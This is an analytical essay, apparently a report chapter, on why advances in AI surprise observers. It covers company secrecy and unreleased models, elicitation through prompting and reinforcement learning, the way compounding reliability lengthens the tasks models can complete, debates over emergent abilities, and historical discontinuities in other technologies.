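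Small tests can be informative if they cover several model sizes, because how fast results improve with size matters more than any single result. Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before co-founding its rival Anthropic, has recalled measuring such trends when models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecasting that they would continue up to $10 billion. His account is from memory and flatters him, but the GPT-3 paper covered eight model sizes, so any reader could draw a similar trend line.

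Most innovations don't need to be tested at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that nearly all the smaller improvements they tested helped by about the same factor at every size they tried. Barnett calculated that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2. A small group can therefore test a typical improvement well, and is likely to misjudge only the rare ones that matter most.

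### Chatbots that stayed inside the company

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT. It described the model in a paper in January 2022. Outsiders could try LaMDA only in limited demonstrations until 2023, when Google used it to power its own chatbot, Bard.

Anthropic also had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 interview, Amodei said the company had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT's release, because it was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to start a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". The interviewer had just asked how Anthropic would answer a cynic who called its mission marketing, so Amodei had a reason to stress the sacrifice.

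ChatGPT probably surprised people more because they had not been able to try a similar chatbot than because they had not read the papers. Google had LaMDA and Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT came out, but both companies had decided to wait before offering a chatbot to the public. If Anthropic had not waited, Claude might have caused the sensation instead, perhaps a few months earlier.

A company that releases a chatbot early may win users and money, but it may also embarrass itself, as Meta did with Galactica. Publishing research brings a company credit and helps it recruit, but it also shows competitors what works. Amodei said that Anthropic published all its research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and that this research had no commercial value for about its first four years. Companies are more guarded about methods that would help a rival. *AI Behind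 Closed Doors* (2025) cites a TechCrunch story in which Amodei warned that spies were after "$100M AI secrets" contained in a few lines of code.

AI companies argue that they would invest less in research if they had to give the results away. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) replies that computer-security firms made the same argument, and that their industry became more open and apparently survived. The comparison may be imperfect, since an AI advance can be a few lines of code, which are easier to copy than a security firm's reputation.

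### What developers disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions cover what goes into building a model, such as data and computing power. 30 cover the model and its release, including its abilities and risks, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about harm. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

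The 2024 and 2025 scores aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that companies disclosed a third less in 2025. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 questions unchanged and made many of the others stricter. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Only 7 companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 in 2024, when those reports supplied much of the new information.

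Some of the fall was probably real, because companies that appeared in both years also lost points. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, although Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost only 2 to 6 each. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it had used, but it then stopped doing so. Still, only three of the 100 questions deal directly with training methods, so the index is a poor guide to how much research companies publish. A company could describe a new algorithm in full and still score badly because it didn't disclose other information, such as its water use.

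By late 2026 companies were also holding back the models themselves. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The more than two dozen people who contributed to the story gave neither their names nor a measure of "far more powerful". But there is public evidence for the gap. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of other proofs.

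In these cases the public learned what a model could do before anyone outside its developer could use it, the reverse of what happened with ChatGPT. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

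The companies withheld the method because publishing it could help attackers, not to protect a trade secret. Defenders need time to switch to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses. Both companies moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. They did not expect the secret to last, and pointed out that laboratories outside the United States also do such research.

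### How long secrets last

Secrets about methods have often lasted only months. OpenAI revealed little about how it trained o1, which it previewed in September 2024, yet DeepSeek matched the model in mathematics by January 2025. Two months later, the *DAPO* team beat DeepSeek's result with a Qwen model and published its code and data. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, found that others had reached comparable performance even though DeepSeek had not released every detail.

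These groups had advantages that readers of an ordinary paper lack. DeepSeek had published its weights, and ByteDance is a very large company. Open weights also don't guarantee openness about everything else, and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 on the transparency index. But knowing that a result is possible, and roughly how somebody got it, seems to be enough for a strong competitor to reproduce it.

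People also take know-how with them when they change jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) observes that confidentiality agreements can stop employees from passing on particular documents but not from using their general expertise in the next job. Amodei, for example, helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and left with several colleagues at the end of 2020 to start Anthropic. Less than two years later, Anthropic had built a chatbot, which it held back from release.

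*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tries to measure how much private techniques improve performance. It compares the benchmark scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, separating the effect of training computation from the effects of release date and developer. Among the most capable models, computation explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. The leading model's training computation had grown about 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the field had an effect equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computation. Private techniques mattered much more among smaller models, where some developers used computation up to 61 times as efficiently as others.

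If that is right, secret methods explain little of the progress at the frontier up to early 2025. The finding may not hold for later models, which depend more on reinforcement learning, and the study could not include unreleased models. Outsiders also lacked the most useful number for forecasting progress, because computing power is one of the things companies disclose least.

### Which surprises come from secrecy

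If people with full access to a system were as surprised as everyone else, secrecy is unlikely to be the main cause. OpenAI's staff knew everything about ChatGPT and still underestimated its popularity at least tenfold. Nobody could have hidden the transformer's growing advantage at scale in 2017, because nobody had measured it yet.

Secrecy matters more for surprises about timing. A rival who reads that a new method works may be a few months behind the inventor, but people who can't use a model and don't know it exists may be behind for as long as the company chooses. In 2022 that delay was roughly six months for Claude and longer for LaMDA. Anyone who judged the state of AI in the autumn of 2026 by the models on sale was relying on old evidence.

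More openness would not have prevented the surprise in 2026, because according to Mills the recent breakthroughs also shocked researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. But outsiders would have learned of them sooner, which would have been useful to people who have to replace their cryptography. It's impossible to say how much sooner, because the two companies have not disclosed when they made their discoveries.

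## Abilities present in a model before anyone draws them out

A developer can't disclose an ability it hasn't found. A model may fail a task when asked one way and succeed when asked another, and nobody can try every way of asking. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, further training, tools or more computation per answer. Some large jumps in AI scores came from better elicitation of models that people could already use.

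### Asking for the working

In the best-known example, from January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues gave models arithmetic word problems preceded by a few solved examples (*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*). Such examples normally contain only a question and its answer, but the team also included the steps in between, which it called a chain of thought.

In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included an example problem with only its answer, the model answered 27. When the same example also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered correctly.

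The content of the reasoning steps seems to matter, beyond the extra computation that each added word brings. When the team had models write a row of dots before answering, they did about as well as with ordinary prompting. Asking for the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more gained from writing out the steps first, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning.

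Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) got much of the same benefit without any examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked it for the final answer. They mainly tested text-davinci-002, a version of InstructGPT that developers could use through OpenAI's API. Their tests included MultiArith and GSM8K, two collections of arithmetic word problems.

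| Prompt given to text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with working | 93.0% | 48.7% |

The model's parameters were identical in all four rows. Kojima and colleagues also list Wei's results for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Its score on GSM8K rose from 17.9% to 56.9% when the examples included the steps to the answer.

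Some gains were less solid. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the added sentence appeared to raise the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when the team changed only the phrase that asked for the final answer, the model scored 54.3% with no reasoning. Guessing would score about the same, so the 12.7% probably reflected answers in the wrong format. The arithmetic gains remained after the same change of phrase. On another set of common-sense questions, the added sentence slightly lowered the score.

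### What an improvement is worth in computation

A 30-point gain on one benchmark may be harder to get than a 30-point gain on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted gains into a common unit. Suppose a model trained with computation C scores higher after some improvement, and an unimproved model would need computation C′ to match it. Then

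compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so its compute-equivalent gain on those benchmarks is more than 20. It showed no significant gain on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

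| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on some benchmarks, none on translation | Unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on others | 5–50 times as much |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on several benchmarks | Up to 10 times as much |
| Agent program that plans, tests and retries (LATS) | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 times as much |
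| Second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times as much |

The agent program is an example of scaffolding, ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly and passes results from one call to the next. GPT-3.5 with the agent program beat GPT-4 with basic prompting.

Most of the improvements in the survey raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some raised it more than a twentyfold increase would. Any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000. Far more organisations can afford that than can afford to train a rival to GPT-4.

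The individual figures are uncertain. The team ran no experiments of its own and relied on papers whose authors had an incentive to choose benchmarks that favored their methods. Some of the comparisons were also unfair. The figure for chain of thought comes from comparing a smaller PaLM that used the technique with the largest PaLM without it. The largest PaLM was trained on too little data for its size, so its extra computation improved it less than it should have, which made chain of thought look better. Data from other models showed much smaller gains.

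A high figure can also mean that extra training computation hardly helps on that benchmark. For one combination of cleaner mathematical data and voting among answers, a straight line fitted to the scores implied a gain of 1,200,000, and the team considered some of these fitted estimates implausible. The measure is meaningless for an agent that can run chemistry experiments, because a language model of any size can't run one on its own.

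We also can't multiply the gains together to estimate their combined effect. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish when several improvements serve the same task, but they had too little data to measure this. Their survey supports the broad claim that cheap improvements can rival a tenfold or hundredfold increase in training compute better than it supports any number in the table.

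### Models trained to reason at length

A developer can also train a model to reason step by step without being asked, as OpenAI did with o1 in 2024. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, described o1 as applying the step-by-step idea both during training and when answering. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1's accuracy improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think per question.

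On the 2024 AIME, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and its later model o1 solved 74% with one answer per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised that to 83%, and having a scoring program choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. OpenAI got the last two increases by using more computation on each problem and changing how it chose an answer, without changing the model.

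A version of o1 with extra training in programming shows the same effect. It scored 213 points on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics problems with the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allowed. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The model could produce gold-medal answers, but it couldn't reliably select them from its other attempts.

DeepSeek made a cleaner before-and-after comparison in January 2025, because it named the model it started from. It trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, rewarding only correct answers and the right format, and showed it no examples of human reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's score on the same AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% with voting among 16 answers. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly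 checked its work and tried alternatives. About four-fifths of the way through training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length and accuracy jumped, evidently because the old limit had been holding it down.

### Capability overhang

A capability overhang is ability that existing models or resources already allow but nobody has yet brought out. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, brought out ability that existing models already had. An overhang can also consist of money and computer chips that nobody has yet used for AI.

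Andy Jones argued in 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared, that large technology companies could already afford a much larger model. Jones estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computation and perhaps another $10 million in labour. A model 100 times larger might cost $1 billion, about 1% of the very roughly $100 billion that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent each year on research and capital investment. The companies would surely pay that, Jones thought, if they believed it would be profitable. Jones considered a shortage of text unlikely, but a hundredfold increase would take about as many chips as Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter. The main thing missing was executives' belief in the technology, and Jones expected GPT-3 to change that within months.

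Companies took years to build the much larger model that Jones had argued they could afford. PaLM, which Google described in 2022, used about eight times GPT-3's training computation, judging by the two models' sizes and the amount of text each was trained on. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used roughly 65 times as much as GPT-3 by the estimates that Davidson and colleagues cite, and its computation cost about a twentieth of the $1 billion Jones had estimated. Jones was therefore right that companies could afford such a model but wrong about how soon they would build one. Nine months after making the argument, Jones admitted that events had fallen well short of it and that people with large budgets had been much harder to convince than expected.

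ChatGPT was a major reason investors were convinced. Microsoft's new investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion, was ten times what Jones had proposed. The money had been available all along, so a large jump was possible, but outsiders had little idea when it would come.

### Does tuning add ability or only expose it?

Many researchers share Huyen's view that tuning draws out abilities a pretrained model already has. If they are right, the abilities that surprised people in ChatGPT were already in its base model, and somebody could in principle have found them there.

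*How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023) tried to trace each ability of the GPT-3.5 family to a stage of training. It concluded that instruction tuning and RLHF added no new abilities, mostly because they used so little data. OpenAI had reported about 77,000 instruction examples, compared with the 300 billion tokens of GPT-3's pretraining. The benchmark results fit this conclusion. The strongest model in the family on many tests was code-davinci-002, the base from which OpenAI made the later chat models, and tuning tended to lower its scores.

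Step-by-step reasoning seems to have a different origin. The original GPT-3 couldn't do it, and an early instruction-tuned version did it badly. Models trained on plenty of computer code did it well, so the essay suggests code as the most likely source, though its evidence is only correlational. If that's right, the prompt "Let's think step by step" would have achieved little with the GPT-3 of 2020, and the untapped ability that Kojima and colleagues found was fairly new.

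The argument from small amounts of data is also weaker for reasoning models. R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million of its own answers, some 20 times as many as InstructGPT produced in its reinforcement learning, and they were often far longer. Whether that much practice creates new ability is a question researchers have tried to settle by giving the untuned model more chances. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

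pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 2% of tries has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. If reinforcement learning only makes existing successes more frequent, the base model should catch up with the trained model as both get more tries.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one try, but fewer when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because the team read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern also held for programming,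 where a guess will hardly ever pass all the tests. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did add ability.

Later experiments found cases where reinforcement learning did more than draw out existing abilities. *KARL* (2026) trained agents on knowledge tasks and reports that they scored higher at every number of tries and solved problems they had never solved before. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could build new combinations of skills if the model already had the separate skills. A model that had instead learned the finished combinations in earlier training matched its reinforcement-trained version within 32 tries.

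An experiment from November 2026 explains much of the disagreement. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying both in turn to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. The models performed each operation almost perfectly but never carried out a sequence that mixed them, even with 64 tries at each of 150 problems.

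Qu then gave all three the same reinforcement learning. Two learned nothing, and the third, Gemma, went from solving 0% of the problems to 48%. According to the training logs, Gemma had already solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once. With GRPO, the training algorithm Qu used, a model learns nothing from a question if all its answers are wrong. After 100 worked combinations, one of the two models that had learned nothing could solve 6% of the problems, and reinforcement learning then raised that to 45%.

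These are toy problems and tiny models, but the mechanism should apply more widely. Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to build on, and it can develop a skill from successes so rare that no ordinary test would find them. Whether that skill counts as new is partly a matter of definition. Even random typing would produce a correct proof with enough tries, so calling an ability "already present" means little without stating how many tries are allowed. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that when reinforcement learning does create ability, the credit belongs to the whole system, including any search or new information that changes what the model tries.

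The claim that tuning only exposes existing ability therefore holds up fairly well for the instruction tuning behind ChatGPT, but it is a poor general rule. For forecasting, a base model's rare successes may matter more than whether tuning is said to expose ability or create it. A base model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries is a good candidate for solving it reliably after training, and anyone can test an open-weight model for such successes.

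### Why a test gives a lower bound

A model that passes a fair test can do the task, but one that fails might still succeed with different prompts, better tools or a larger budget. A score is therefore a lower bound on what someone could achieve with the same model. For example, text-davinci-002 scored about 10% on GSM8K with a plain prompt and 41% when one sentence was added. Combining that sentence with eight worked examples raised the score to 51.5%.

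Even a test aimed directly at a skill can miss it. Qu trained some models on one operation alone and then on 300 mixed sequences. These models scored about 0% when asked to perform the second operation by itself, although they sometimes used it correctly inside a complete solution.

The bound can also overstate a model's ability if the model guesses well or has seen the questions in training. An ability that takes 1,000 answers and a good way to choose among them is real, but few users will pay for it until somebody makes it cheaper.

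Davidson and colleagues concluded that people testing for dangerous abilities should use the best improvements available, and that developers should leave a safety margin for improvements nobody has invented yet. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which they cite, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time. Even at that rate, a model has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent tries.

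The margin has to last as long as people can use the model. If they use it through an API, the developer can watch for dangerous improvements and cut off whoever makes them. It can do neither once people have downloaded the weights.

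## How steady progress produces sudden usefulness

An ability that shows up once in a hundred tries may interest researchers, but it is no use to most other people, who need results they can rely on. Most tasks have many steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. A model can therefore improve steadily for years and still seem to become useful all at once.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

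Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, whatever happened on the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the task. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, three with probability p × p × p, and so on. For n steps,

P(success) = pⁿ

To find the length of task that the model completes half the time, set pⁿ equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

half-success length = ln 0.5 / ln p

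| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Half-success length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

A model that improves from 0.90 to 0.99 on a test of single steps gains nine points, but its success rate on a 100-step task rises from about one in 38,000 attempts to more than one in three.

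When errors are rare, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that length. Suppose a developer starts with an error rate of 10% and halves it every year. Accuracy per step goes from 90% to 95%, 97.5%, 98.8% and 99.4%, so progress seems to be slowing. But success on 100-step tasks goes from 0.003% to 0.6%, 8%, 28% and 53%. Someone who tried the model on these tasks after the first year would have seen it fail more than 99 times in 100, while someone who tried it three years later would see it succeed more often than not.

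Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number assigned to it, then named some of the words and asked for the sum of their numbers. In one version, the model got all the named words at once, and the researchers looked for the longest sequence it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula held exactly, their accuracies per step would be about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet would score almost the same on an ordinary short test, yet GPT-5 could handle a task five times as long.

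### Errors that cluster, spread or get fixed

The formula assumes that steps are independent and that nobody repairs a mistake, but errors tend to cluster in difficult tasks. Suppose a model never errs on half of its tasks and gets 80% of the steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 90%, so the formula predicts that it will complete 35% of ten-step tasks and almost no 100-step tasks. It actually completes 55% of the ten-step tasks and half of the 100-step tasks. Progress then looks more like a gradual spread from easy tasks to hard ones.

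One error can also lead to another. In a second version of the adding task, Sinha and colleagues gave models one word at a time and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, was almost perfect on the first word, but within 15 words it was more likely than not to have made a mistake. The researchers then planted errors among the models' past answers in the conversation. The more errors there were, the worse a model did on the hundredth word, and larger models were no less affected. Models trained to reason at length before answering largely avoided the problem.

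A step can be harder inside a longer task, even without an earlier mistake. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small reasoning model a chain of 24 simple calculations, either as the whole task or as the first half of a chain of 48. The model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when they were the first half. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

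Correction has the opposite effect. If an agent notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes, its effective accuracy per step is

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)

An agent that errs on 10% of steps but corrects nine in ten of its errors is as reliable as one that errs on 1%. Correcting those errors raises its completion rate on ten-step tasks from 35% to 90%, even though the individual steps are no easier for it. Kwa and colleagues read through failed attempts and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an early GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked.

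We don't know how these effects balance out in real work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the simple formula to METR's data, using minutes of human working time instead of steps. If an AI is equally likely to fail in every minute, its time horizon works like a radioactive half-life. An AI that succeeds at half of one-day tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-day tasks. It would reach 99% success only on tasks about a seventieth as long as the one-day tasks. With horizons doubling every seven months, AI would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after it reached 50%. People who can discard failed attempts would therefore find AI useful years before people who need nearly every attempt to succeed.

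The simple model was too optimistic about high reliability. It predicts that tasks completed 80% of the time are about a third as long as those completed half the time, but Kwa and colleagues measured them at a quarter to a sixth. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate, persuaded by an analysis in which Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve:

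P(success) = e^−(t/λ)^k

Here t is the length of the task in human time and λ sets the scale. When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when k is less than 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of k of about 0.6 for AI agents, which means the tasks an AI completes 99% of the time are only about 1/1,160 as long as those it completes half the time. But METR's curve fits the data slightly better and gives a task length for 99% success about 20 times as long as Hamilton's, so Ord concluded that this length is deeply uncertain.

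Zhao showed that the data can't establish a falling failure rate either. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, produces the same kind of curve, because the longer tasks that an AI completes are mostly the easy ones. These objections cast doubt on the exact numbers in the table, but not on the conclusion that small gains in reliability can greatly lengthen the tasks an AI can do.

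### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, drew attention to dozens of abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores jumped. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

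A model's failure on a test can mislead experts about what a larger model could do. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given a single example, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing with the same general design and about three times as many parameters.

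Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most such jumps come from the way researchers grade the answers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct choice first. Under exact match, a model gets credit for a five-digit sum only if all five digits are right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises smoothly from 0.5 to 0.9, its score rises from 3% to 59%. With partial credit for each correct digit, the improvement would look gradual. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that 25 of 29 metrics showed no emergence.

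A multiple-choice question has only one step, but it has a pass mark. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple model of this. A hidden score z rises smoothly with the size s of the model, and the model passes when z exceeds a threshold τ:

z = a · log s + b, pass if z > τ

A test result can go from fail to pass at a single model size even though the underlying improvement is gradual. For example, as models get larger, the probability they give the right choice may rise from 20% to 28% to 36%, but they get credit only once that choice is more likely than any other.

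Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that larger models assigned more probability to the correct answer even while their scores stayed near chance. They considered this explanation incomplete because it doesn't show why models start to get the steps themselves right or let anyone predict when the score will jump.

Later experiments support a middle position. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests on MMLU and C-Eval with two metrics that have no pass mark, including the probability a model gave to the correct choice. Performance was still flat at first and rose only once the model's error at predicting ordinary text fell below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps, because researchers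 have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures during single training runs.

But users also need results that meet all-or-nothing standards. A tax return with one wrong figure is wrong, and a program with one misplaced character may not run. If a model's accuracy per digit rises smoothly while its accuracy on whole sums jumps, someone who needs whole sums sees a sudden improvement, so it would be odd to call the jump a mirage.

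A smooth measure can reveal progress before users notice any, which makes it useful for forecasting, but only if somebody chooses it in advance and knows how it translates into finished tasks. In its 2025 approach to AI safety, Google DeepMind warned that researchers who pick the smooth measure after seeing the jump may be relying on hindsight. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, adds that nobody has tested models on every possible task, and nobody can plot a trend for an ability they have not thought to test.

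### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

Scores on one recent benchmark rose faster than compounding reliability would suggest. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player must work out. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz separately reported 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

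We can make a rough check with the formula pⁿ if we treat the score as a chance of success. Going from 1% to 70.3% then requires the half-success length to grow by a factor of ln 0.01 / ln 0.703, or about 13, whatever the number of steps. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, that length would have grown 2.2-fold, enough to lift a score of 1% to 12%. Doubling every four months would have lifted it to 32%. Either the models improved at these games much faster than at METR's tasks, or the simple formula doesn't describe the games.

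Several things could have contributed. Developers could have trained their models on similar games once they knew about the benchmark. A model that can't work out a game's goal may fail at everything that follows, so one new skill could let it pass many levels at once. How testers run the model also matters. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, the same Astra model scored 30 points higher, reaching 100%.

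The rise was sudden for anyone who used the benchmark to judge what AI could do. It is harder to say whether it was a discontinuity, because the benchmark was new and the first scores were too close to zero to show a trend that outsiders could extrapolate.

### Jumps in older technologies

To find out how often technologies really jump, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent several years collecting historical cases. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate:

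discontinuity = (new value − last value) / earlier rate − years since the last value

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new invention now takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in 5 years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported on 37 technological trends, though the project page counts 38. It found ten clear jumps, each worth more than a century of earlier progress.

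| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
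| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Another five events were clear jumps, each equal to between 10 and 100 years of progress at the previous rate. A further 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best guess of the trend, and often more than a hundred, but the earlier data were too noisy or sparse to make this remarkable.

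We can't use these figures to estimate how often an ordinary technology jumps, because the group chose trends that somebody suspected of jumping. It asked for suggestions on social media, offered a bounty for them and searched for images of abrupt graphs. AI Impacts (2019) describes the resulting collection as heavily skewed towards large discontinuities. About a third of the trends contained at least one clear jump of more than a century's progress, but the share among technologies in general is probably lower. Even in this collection, such jumps accounted for only about 14% of total progress.

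The size of a jump also depends on the curve a researcher draws through the earlier points. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that approached infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve like that. Researchers also had to judge whether a jump counted as clear. Grace expected that more work might change one or two items on the list of clear jumps but would be surprised if it changed more than three.

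In the collection, jumps were much more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to a product's whole purpose, such as the value of shipping. Trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the unclear ones, while trends in all other measures averaged 0.7. A score on a narrow AI benchmark may be more like the size of a ship than the value of shipping. Jumps also tended to mark the start of faster growth. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump, although Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking.

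An advance's fame was a poor guide to whether it departed sharply from the earlier trend. The group looked for jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. It found none in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition in 2012, when a program called AlexNet won the field's main contest and started the boom in deep learning. The AlexNet result is weak evidence because the earlier trend covered only two years. Still, an advance can evidently change a whole field without departing far from its trend.

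### How planes beat ships across the Atlantic

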